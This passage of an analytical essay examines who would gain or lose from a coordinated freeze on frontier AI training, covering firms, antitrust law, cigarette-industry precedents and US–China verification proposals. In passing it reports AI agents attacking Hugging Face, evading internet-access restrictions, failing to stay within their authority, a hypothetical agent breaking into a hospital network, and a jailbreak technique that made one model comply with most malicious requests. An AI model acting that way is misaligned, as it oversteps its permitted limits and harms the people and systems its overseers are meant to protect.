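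Google would probably gain the most of the three. It designs its own AI chips and can distribute its models through its search engine, Android phones and office software. Its advertising income would let it sell AI cheaply for years. Its model is close enough to the best that few customers would notice the gap if a freeze made it permanent. Google has also invested in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, so it would benefit if Anthropic did well.

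### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI have spent heavily to catch up, and a freeze would make part of that spending useless for that purpose. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever. It also reports a $40 billion deal in which SpaceX, which owns xAI, will lease AI chips and servers.

Both could still use the chips to serve customers. Meta has billions of users on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and its Muse Spark model was four points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index in May, well within the margin of error. A freeze that preserved this gap might hurt Meta little among people who use AI to draft messages, though it would hurt more among programmers.

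xAI has less of an audience, but it gained customers in September without having the best model. The share of firms on Ramp that paid it rose by 0.6 percentage points, which Kharazian attributes to a popular product, Grok Bot. A firm can take business from the leaders this way during a freeze. It would still have to give up the chance that its large data centres would one day produce the best model, and investors have probably paid for that chance as well.

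### The objections of smaller firms

Several smaller companies criticised the slowdown in September 2026. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian firm Cohere, told NPR that "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown is not a neutral safety policy". He said it would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, thought people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own position.

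Alvaro Bedoya is a former commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. He said that when powerful incumbents lock up a market, smaller rivals can no longer compete on product, quality or service, and have to sell themselves to an incumbent or go out of business.

Bedoya is right about the quality of the underlying models. His argument is weaker for products and service, because firms could still compete on these during a training freeze, and they might matter more. A firm like Perplexity, whose main product is a search service, could benefit from cheaper models. Cohere and the French company Mistral sell their own models, so a freeze would put them at more risk. Fewer than 1 percent of American firms on Ramp pay Mistral, so it has few American customers to lose, but a freeze would remove its best hope of winning more.

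Frosst's objection also depends on which companies the limits would cover. If only the four leading companies agreed to slow down, Cohere could continue at full speed and would have a better chance of catching up, just as firms outside a cartel can profit when its members produce less. A law that bound every developer would have the effect he fears. His complaint about private coordination is therefore stronger as an argument about who should write the rules than as a prediction of who would lose.

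Alberto expects other companies to struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI even without a freeze. If so, a freeze would take little from the smaller firms that they could realistically have gained. It would still keep them from improving in absolute terms, and some of their investors may be counting on a better outcome than is realistic.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has a different objection, which concerns regulation of firms that continue training. In Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs more easily than firms with many small custom models. The arithmetic supports him. A compliance programme costing $50 million a year would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 10 percent of the revenue of a firm that earned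 $500 million. A complete stop would need fewer risk reports and so would impose less of this burden. (Amodei's plan also exempts companies well behind the frontier.)

### Open-weight developers and suppliers

Open-weight models limit what other AI firms can charge, because any hosting company can sell access to one for little more than the cost of running it. A freeze would keep them about three months behind the best closed models on general tests. Customers would have no reason to pay extra for a closed model if an open one already did their work well enough, and with no new releases to try, they would have more time to discover whether it did.

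Developers of open-weight models might fare worse under a freeze than the models themselves. Some publish weights to attract attention and customers for the next, better version. Without a next version, a developer would have to rely on income from hosting or support, competing with companies that had spent nothing on training.

The effect on chip makers depends on how much of their sales goes to training and how quickly customers find other uses for the hardware. A freeze would immediately lower demand for training chips and free existing ones to serve users. Long contracts such as Anthropic's give cloud companies some protection, but conditional contracts give them less. If a freeze looked likely to last, customers would try to renegotiate.

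Suppliers also matter politically. Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. A chip maker's shareholders may oppose a freeze even if they think the leading laboratories would gain from it.

### Leaders' margins under a ceiling

The smaller firms object on the assumption that a freeze would hold every firm at its current level. If it instead let every firm train up to the leader's level, the leader's premium would disappear as the laggards caught up.

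In the earlier example, the leader can charge $3 more than a laggard 12 points behind. If each point is worth 25 cents, the premium over the laggard that depends on diffusion would fall to about $1.76 after three months, 94 cents after six and nothing after a year. Over that year, the leader would collect a little over a third of the premium it would have collected under a stop.

Actual margins leave little room for such a fall. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. If its prices fell by 21 percent, as average token prices on Ramp did in October, and its sales volume and costs stayed the same, it would make a loss of about 13 percent of revenue. Savings on training would offset some of the loss. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, or 55 percent of revenue, and a leader waiting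 at a ceiling wouldn't need to spend as much.

The leader would keep some advantages after the laggards caught up. Customers have already connected its models to their own systems and checked their security, and more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over 12 months. But five customers account for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and customers that large have good reason and enough staff to test a cheaper model that performs just as well.

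A leader that wanted only to protect its profits would therefore ask for a stop and oppose a ceiling. When a leading firm supports a ceiling near its current level, the proposal is harder to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

OpenAI twice paused some of its training in 2026 while it kept selling its models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the stage of training that prepares models for release. It announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September, after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

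Ramp's figures cover the months before, during and after. The July figures come from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, and the August figures are derived from the monthly changes Kharazian reports.

| 2026 | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI | Events at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Almost 44% | Almost 40% | Attack on Hugging Face |
| August | About 43.6% | About 39.5% | First pause |
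| September | 43.8% | 40.6% | GPT-6 Astra goes on sale, second pause begins |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | No release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

October's figures give mixed evidence on whether the second pause hurt OpenAI. Anthropic gained a percentage point while OpenAI gained nothing, which would fit with the pause having hurt OpenAI. But token spending on Ramp rose more at OpenAI (2.1 percent) than at Anthropic (0.5 percent), where it had fallen by 13 percent in September.

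OpenAI also did well over the third quarter as a whole, which included the first pause. Its annualised revenue grew by more than 70 percent, and its annualised revenue from businesses doubled. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 45 percent. The two measures differ slightly, but Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. He blames the models on sale. Customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and worried about how long Anthropic kept their data, whereas Astra impressed them.

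OpenAI's rivals gained rank in November, when Anthropic's new Fable 5.2 beat Astra on both benchmarks described earlier and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat Astra on one. OpenAI might have had a stronger model in the comparison if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But Anthropic was also holding back, delaying the pretraining of its next model and postponing some releases.

Investors became more cautious about OpenAI. By the start of December, it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale. The size of OpenAI's losses also gave investors reason to be cautious, so the pauses may have contributed little.

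Customers pay for models that are already on sale, so training interrupted in August affects what they can buy months later. Two weeks is probably too short to show up in sales. The episode is somewhat reassuring for a firm considering a brief pause by itself. It is weaker evidence about a freeze, because OpenAI's rivals were free to continue and customers could expect all of them to release better models soon. Ramp's customers also include many technology firms but exclude most of the largest companies.

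### Musk and the 2023 letter

Elon Musk, founder of the laggard xAI, signed an earlier call for a pause, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. The letter asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada earlier in March, and he announced the company in July.

The ceiling proposed in the letter was GPT-4's level. xAI had no model then, so it could have made a lot of progress before the ceiling affected it. Its first model, Grok, came out that November and scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. The pause would therefore have allowed xAI to build Grok while preventing OpenAI from training anything more powerful than GPT-4.

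This shows that a laggard can have both commercial and safety reasons to support a pause, if the rule lets it catch up. It doesn't prove that Musk signed for commercial reasons. He had been warning about the dangers of AI for years, and most other signatories had no AI company to protect. OpenAI didn't sign, and no laboratory adopted the pause.

### Cigarettes after the advertising ban

American cigarette companies once had to end an expensive form of competition at the same time. In 1969, with Congress considering restrictions, they offered to stop advertising on television and radio, and asked for protection from antitrust law so they could stop together. Congress instead banned the advertisements, effective 2 January 1971.

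In a 1988 study of share prices, Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin found that the ban made cigarette companies' shareholders richer. In 1991 Woodrow Eckard found that concentration in the industry had been declining before the ban and stopped declining afterwards. Market shares also became more stable and profit margins rose. Frosst and Bedoya expect a freeze to have the same effects on AI.

The saving on advertising was temporary. According to the FTC, the companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell from $361 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. As they turned to magazines, billboards and promotions, it rose to $491 million by 1975, about as much as before the ban after adjusting for inflation. AI firms that could no longer spend on training might similarly shift the money to sales staff, discounts and data centres.

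The ban on television cigarette advertising also didn't keep the leader in front. Philip Morris had about a sixth of the market in 1970 and nearly a third by 1980, and in 1983 it overtook R.J. Reynolds as the largest American cigarette company. An established laggard with a popular brand could still overtake the leader, but a newcomer that needed television to introduce itself had a harder time, much as a new AI firm would if it couldn't train a model.

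The end of broadcast cigarette advertising is an imperfect precedent for a training freeze, for two reasons. First, from 1967 broadcasters had to carry free anti-smoking messages to balance the advertisements. Most of these messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and their loss helped the companies' sales regardless of any change in competition. Second, advertising mainly moved smokers between brands, while training makes AI models more useful and brings in new customers, so AI firms that stopped training would give up more than the cigarette companies did.

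### An exemption for small cigarette companies

A later agreement was meant to avoid penalising small firms. In November 1998 the four largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits by 46 states, promising to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to restrict their marketing. They raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack the same day. Smaller companies that owed the states nothing could have undercut the four, so the settlement gave them a reason to join.

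A small company that signed within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share or 125 percent of its 1997 share, whichever was higher. For example, a company with 1 percent of the market in 1997 and 1.1 percent in 1998 could sell up to 1.25 percent without paying. If it grew to 2 percent, it would owe payments on the extra 0.75 percentage points.

The exemption was a good deal for a company that wanted to stay small, because it could charge nearly as much as the large companies without sharing their costs. But it did not help a small company catch up, because each sale above the exempt share required about the same payments as a large company's sale.

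Companies that refused to join the tobacco settlement grew faster than those that joined. Their combined market share rose from less than half a percent in 1997 to around 8 percent in 2003, and the large companies lost more business to them than they had planned for. The states had required these firms to pay into escrow accounts, but a loophole let many of them recover most of the money. The states eventually closed it.

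A similar exemption from an AI freeze could let small firms keep training as long as their share of sales stayed below a limit. It might satisfy a firm that serves a particular country or industry, but it would offer much less to one that hopes to lead. A cigarette company with a small market share does a small share of the harm, but an AI firm with few customers could still build a dangerous model, so regulators would also have to limit what exempt firms could train.

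### Why firms can't simply agree to stop

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Any firm may stop training on its own, but if several firms agree to stop, they are agreeing to limit the quality of what they sell. A court may treat such an agreement much like one to limit output or fix prices.

Good intentions are a poor defence to an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an association couldn't overrule that decision by arguing that competition was dangerous. The Justice Department's 1969 case against American car makers is even closer to an AI slowdown. The department accused them of conspiring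 to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled.

Four subscribers to AI services are making this argument in a lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over the companies' support for pacing. The complaint, summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), treats the chief executives' public replies to Amodei's essay as acceptance of his offer. It also alleges that representatives of several companies had been meeting regularly since July.

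The plaintiffs say they will pay the same monthly price for models that improve more slowly, which their complaint calls a "quality-adjusted overcharge". Even a small overcharge could be expensive for the companies, because successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses. If slower progress made a subscription worth $2 a month less, ten million subscribers would lose $240 million a year, and the companies would owe $720 million.

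The plaintiffs argue that the law doesn't let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that AI is safe. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that their lawyer, Nick Rowley, thinks AI could kill everyone if private agreements among the largest companies control its safety, and that the complaint calls Amodei's proposal a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability.

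The plaintiffs may have trouble proving either an agreement or a loss. Several executives have said publicly that they favour a slowdown, but that is not obviously a contract, and the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the effects on products haven't appeared yet. As of 3 October, the court had not certified a class and none of the companies had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and the court had scheduled a first conference for 23 December.

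Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The companies' requests seem to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. But Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

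Antitrust officials of both parties were unsympathetic to the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). His predecessor Lina Khan thought existing laws could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

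Kanter's point covers only part of what a freeze needs. According to Mondaq's analysis, government guidance from 2014 lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of an attack. The guidance doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Two laboratories could therefore warn each other about an escaped agent with little legal risk, but they would take a much larger risk if they agreed to delay their next models.

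The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September mostly stays on the safer side of that line. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, and that each promised internal controls and outside audits. None of these controls limits how fast a company may improve its models.

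Companies can avoid most of the antitrust risk by asking for a law, because the courts protect joint lobbying and a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring. A related protection helped the cigarette companies. A wholesaler claimed their 1998 settlement had created a cartel, and in 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that the complaint described an antitrust violation but ruled for the companies because they had made the agreement with state governments. By November, Amodei was arguing that the only way to ensure every company complied was "to mandate it in law".

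A law also gives the laggards more influence than a private agreement among the leaders does, since they have no vote in such an agreement but can lobby Congress for exemptions, a later start, or a cap on training instead of a halt.

### Paying a rival to stop

Antitrust law is an even bigger obstacle to side payments. In the earlier example, the leader could make a freeze acceptable by paying the laggard between 0.51 and 0.69. If both were American firms, the leader would be paying a competitor not to compete.

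Drug companies have made similar deals, in which the maker of a patented drug paid the maker of a cheaper generic version to drop its patent challenge and enter the market later. The companies could then share monopoly profits, while patients paid more. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that such payments can break antitrust law, and that a large payment without a good explanation is itself a sign that the deal may harm competition. An AI leader could argue that it was paying for safety, but it would have to persuade a court despite the 1978 decision.

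The leader could buy the laggard, which would compensate the laggard's owners and end its separate programme. But regulators can block a merger that reduces competition, and a purchase by Anthropic or Google would leave the market more concentrated than a payment to the laggard would. Bedoya described a sale to an incumbent as one of two bad outcomes for a firm that a freeze had locked out.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety. It promised, without any payment, to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values and its concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

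The promise reverses the usual positions, because the laggard would stop and the leader would continue. It also gives OpenAI wide discretion to decide whether its rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and to negotiate the details case by case. OpenAI has given no public sign of applying the promise to Anthropic, even after Anthropic's models moved ahead on some benchmarks. OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing, but an agreement with Anthropic about how to help and what OpenAI would receive in return would have to satisfy the same antitrust law as any other deal between rivals.

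## How the United States and China each read a freeze

The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading AI developers, and no antitrust law stops their governments from agreeing to slow AI down. But President Trump has refused to slow down because he wants to keep the American lead, and Chinese state media have claimed that a slowdown would protect an American monopoly. A freeze's effect on either country would depend partly on which of their strengths it covers.

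### Who is ahead, and in what

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The gap between the countries is much wider on some other measures, and China leads on several of them.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models | Ahead | About 7 months behind |
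| AI computing power of the top laboratories | About 16 times China's | |
| Planned output of the main AI chip maker in 2026 | 100 (Nvidia) | 4 (Huawei) |
| Electricity generated in 2024 | About 4,400 TWh | About 10,000 TWh |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| Share of downloads of new open-weight models, year to August 2025 | 16% | 17% |

The figure for computing power is the Institute for Progress estimate used earlier. The chip figures, measured in total processing performance, come from an analysis cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for tighter export controls. The same analysis forecasts that Huawei's output will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027, which would mean no growth for Huawei if Nvidia doubled its output that year. The comparison leaves out chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and American chips that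 Chinese firms smuggle in or rent abroad.

China's advantage in electricity is growing. The increase in its output in 2024 alone was more than three times what all American data centres consumed. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics. They are a rough guide to AI deployment because many of the machines use little AI, but they show how much more automated equipment Chinese factories are adding. The download figures come from a study by MIT and Hugging Face.

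A stop to training would freeze the seven-month gap between models, but everything else in the table could still change. Chinese firms could go on putting slightly weaker models into factories and selling them abroad. Anthropic thinks that faster adoption at home and cheap exports could give China advantages that outweigh weaker models. If so, a long stop might suit China, since it would halt competition where the United States is strongest. But running models also takes chips, and American firms would have far more of them to spare once training stopped.

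An equal cap on computing power would force American laboratories to shrink but would not affect most Chinese ones. A freeze on chip production would hurt China more, because it would stop Huawei from catching up and let the Americans keep the chips they already have. American negotiators would therefore do best to ask for limits on training or on new chip factories, and Chinese negotiators for an equal cap on computing power.

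The American lead in chips also depends on other countries. TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips in Taiwan, using Dutch machines. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* therefore compares China with the United States and its partners combined. A freeze that covered chips would need cooperation from governments that had no part in negotiating it.

### Washington wants to talk from ahead

Anthropic published its paper on 14 May 2026, while Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, as a Fudan University commentary on the summit noted. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has secured its lead of 12 to 24 months, so China has no models comparable to 2028's American ones until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the controls leak and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

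Anthropic prefers that the United States have a large lead because it expects the country that builds the best AI to shape the rules for using it, and fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use it for automated repression. It also thinks a close race would push firms in both countries to release models without testing them properly. It expects safety talks with China to go best if the lead is large, because that would give Washington leverage.

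The models of AI races described earlier give some reason to doubt this, because a larger lead can make the laggard less willing to stop. Anthropic also describes the competition as having no finish line. A leader that believes this has no obvious point at which its lead is big enough for it to stop.

The paper's argument about Chinese safety practices is stronger. Only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round a model's refusals, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. If such differences last, a ceiling that let Chinese models catch up in capability would add to the danger. An agreement could reduce that danger by requiring the same safety tests of both sides, which would be easier for Beijing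 to accept than a permanent gap.

Trump has been less interested in stopping at any point. He said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

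Some Americans want to bargain sooner. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze with China. If talks began soon, they would start from a gap of about seven months instead of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for, so China would have less to lose by signing. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, urged the government to raise pacing with China in September. It argued that an agreement would require mutual self-interest, not trust.

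MIRI, whose draft treaty would halt the most dangerous AI development, possibly for decades, concedes that this would give up the American technological lead, which is nearly the opposite of the Chinese charge that a slowdown protects an American monopoly. The two sides differ over which American advantage matters. A halt would let American firms keep the models they have today, but the United States would lose what its much larger stock of chips would have produced later.

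### What Beijing has asked for

Chinese complaints about American dominance are older than the debate over pacing. In October 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, an obvious reference to American chip controls. At the two countries' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions.

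China has also presented itself as the representative of countries with little AI of their own. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

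China has been asking for fewer limits on who may obtain AI technology, and a freeze would add one. India rejected the nuclear test ban in 1996 partly because the ban let the countries with the most test data keep their advantage. China could make the same complaint about an AI freeze and would find sympathy among governments with no frontier laboratories.

State media's charge of monopoly is persuasive against the restrictions on China that Amodei attached to his plan, because they would keep China behind even if both countries were under the same speed limit. The charge is weaker against an equal speed limit without those restrictions, since that would also stop American laboratories from getting further ahead.

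Some prominent Chinese scientists want limits too. In October 2025 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. A ban only on superintelligence would leave Chinese laboratories plenty of room to catch up. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued in Paris in February 2025 that open-source AI lets more people find its faults, and that the secrecy of the big American companies makes people nervous. Openness would also spread the technology, which helps whoever is behind.

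Arms control with a stronger rival has bad associations in Beijing. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts a conversation there in which its American writer said that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The writer's counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark isn't a government position, but it suggests why the precedent Americans favour may not reassure a country that is behind.

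### Plan A: catching up under a shared ceiling

The most detailed proposal for an agreement between the two countries is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in *AI 2040* in July 2026. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 under the plan, rather than in 2030 as it would without decisive action by both governments.

The United States proposes the deal after a series of alarming new models convinces it that it has lost control of events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments order chip makers to sell only to licensed customers. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect, where monitoring equipment shows each side what the other is running. The AI Futures Project estimates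 that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. The equipment would take a year or two to develop.

| Date in the scenario | What both countries do | What the side behind gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Sign the agreement, then count chips and audit data centres | A view of the leader's research, in return for admitting inspectors |
| Early 2030s | Train better models under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both | Time to reach the ceiling, and access to the models |
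| 2035 | Pause at the level of top human experts | Models as good as the leader's |
| 2040 | Restart, once they trust their AI systems | A start from the same level |

Plan A is a rising ceiling followed by a freeze. The laggard should have caught up by the time the freeze begins. The transparency rules would help it catch up by letting it study American methods openly instead of distilling American models.

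The two countries would still differ in how many copies of a model they could run. If both had models as good as top human experts but the United States had 16 times as many chips, it could run 16 times as many of these artificial experts. The plan partly deals with this by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to monitored economic zones. Astral Codex Ten explains that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would be nine times higher after ten years than at the start. China would still want a rule for sharing out new chips before it signed.

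Secret work would be more useful to the side with more chips. If the 16-to-1 ratio applied to the countries' total stocks and each hid 1.5 percent, the secret American chips would equal nearly a quarter of all the chips in China. Astral Codex Ten reports that a hidden Chinese programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By Gan's formula, an American programme with 16 times as many chips would do research four times as fast, finishing a ten-year job in about two and a half years. China would therefore need much stricter checks on American chips than the United States would on Chinese ones.

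Gan's model also casts doubt on whether a five-year pause would last. Verified safety research on both sides would extend cooperation from 18.9 months to 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8, but the pause would need 60 months. However, Gan assumes that a cheating country can use its growing stock of computing power, while Plan A would keep nearly all chips under inspection. The plan may be more vulnerable to an open breach. The data centres would stand on national territory, like the atomic plants that worried Baruch in 1946, so a government could expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

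The timing of a breach would determine who lost most from it. If the deal failed in 2030, the United States would still have most of its lead. If it failed after 2035, the United States would be level with China in models when the race resumed, though perhaps still ahead in chips. A collapse of the Baruch plan halfway through would have favoured the leader instead.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the people who wrote the plan individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. These figures imply about a 2 to 8 percent chance that it happens and survives a decade intact. Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs.

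The LessWrong post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for giving a lot of detail on making computing power visible but no procedure for making decisions. The two countries would have to decide repeatedly when to raise the ceiling, and the side that had just reached it would often want to go on while the other wanted more time. China, as the laggard, would be in a much stronger position with a veto than under a rule that raised the ceiling automatically.

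Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that an easier start would be for the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He reasons that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, which follows if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on advances spreading from American ones. Chinese laboratories would still gain ground while China considered the invitation, so Washington could not leave it open for long.

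### The 2026 dialogue

The two governments have started with dialogue, a much smaller step. Their delegations discussed AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. At the end of the visit, on 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's State Council used almost the same words but called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and contain no commitment to limit development.

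An incident channel doesn't weaken either country's position in the race, which probably made it easy to accept, but running it will be difficult. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which incidents to share. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. If the United States reported that an American agent had broken into a hospital network, Beijing would learn something about what unreleased American models could do.

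Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

The agenda grew a little in November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The side with weaker safety practices would gain the most from such an exchange, and both would benefit from its improvement.

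After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's more general account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding goes further than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

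None of this interrupted the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the race for AI supremacy. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

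### Would being behind make China refuse or accept?

One common argument is that China would refuse a freeze because it is behind. China's record in nuclear diplomacy gives this some support. In 2020 the United States wanted China to join arms control talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, replied that China would be happy to join the next day if the United States, which had nearly 20 times as many warheads, came down to China's level. China did sign the nuclear test ban despite having run far fewer tests than the United States, but only after finishing the tests it wanted.

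The opposite argument is that China would accept a freeze because it is behind. Astral Codex Ten makes this argument for Plan A, saying that China shares American worries about safety and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would benefit it.

Both arguments are incomplete because being behind lowers China's race share as well as its frozen share. Whether China should sign depends on the difference between the two shares and on the danger of racing. The next table uses the earlier example, in which survival is worth 1, control is worth 4, and a freeze costs as much as a race.

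| Share China expects from a race | Lowest frozen share it accepts if the risks are 2% (freeze) and 5% (race) | Lowest frozen share it accepts if the risks are 10% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38% | 18% |
| 25% | 23% | 8% |
| 10% | 9% | Any |

If China sees little danger, its response to a freeze that locks in a 25 percent share depends on the share it expects from the race. It refuses the freeze if it expects 40 percent and accepts if it expects only 25 percent, even though it is equally far behind today in both cases.

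Fear of an American victory also makes China more willing to sign, but the fear must be very strong to change its decision. Suppose China has a 40 percent chance of winning all the control, and an American victory would destroy part of what survival is worth to China. With the smaller risks, it would accept a 25 percent frozen share only if defeat destroyed about 90 percent of that value. A government that expected to lose only markets and influence would therefore keep racing, while one that expected to lose power altogether might sign if it trusted the freeze to prevent that.

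The evidence about what China expects is mixed. McGuire's remark suggests that the Chinese government still hopes to catch up. Bessent reported that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy while China built up its own chip industry, which also suggests that China is planning for a long race. But Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese laboratories who fear falling further behind because they lack computing power. The executives may be right about the next two years and the government about the next ten, in which case China would find a short freeze easier to accept than a long one.

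China would probably refuse to stop at today's levels, at least while it believes that it can catch up and that the danger is modest. A ceiling that leaves it room to advance is a much better offer, and the claim that China would accept a freeze is most plausible for a plan like that. The United States would then be harder to persuade. If it expects 60 percent of control from a race, it should accept an even division of control only once it puts the risk of racing at about 14 percent, assuming a 2 percent risk under the agreement. If its lead is large enough for it to expect 75 percent, that threshold rises to about 27 percent.

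## Paying the laggard: money, shares of the benefits and grace periods

A leader that doesn't want the laggard to catch up could pay it to stop where it is. Antitrust law makes that difficult between American firms, but governments are free to do it. They have paid one another to give up ozone-destroying chemicals, nuclear warheads and reactors.

### What a payment has to cover

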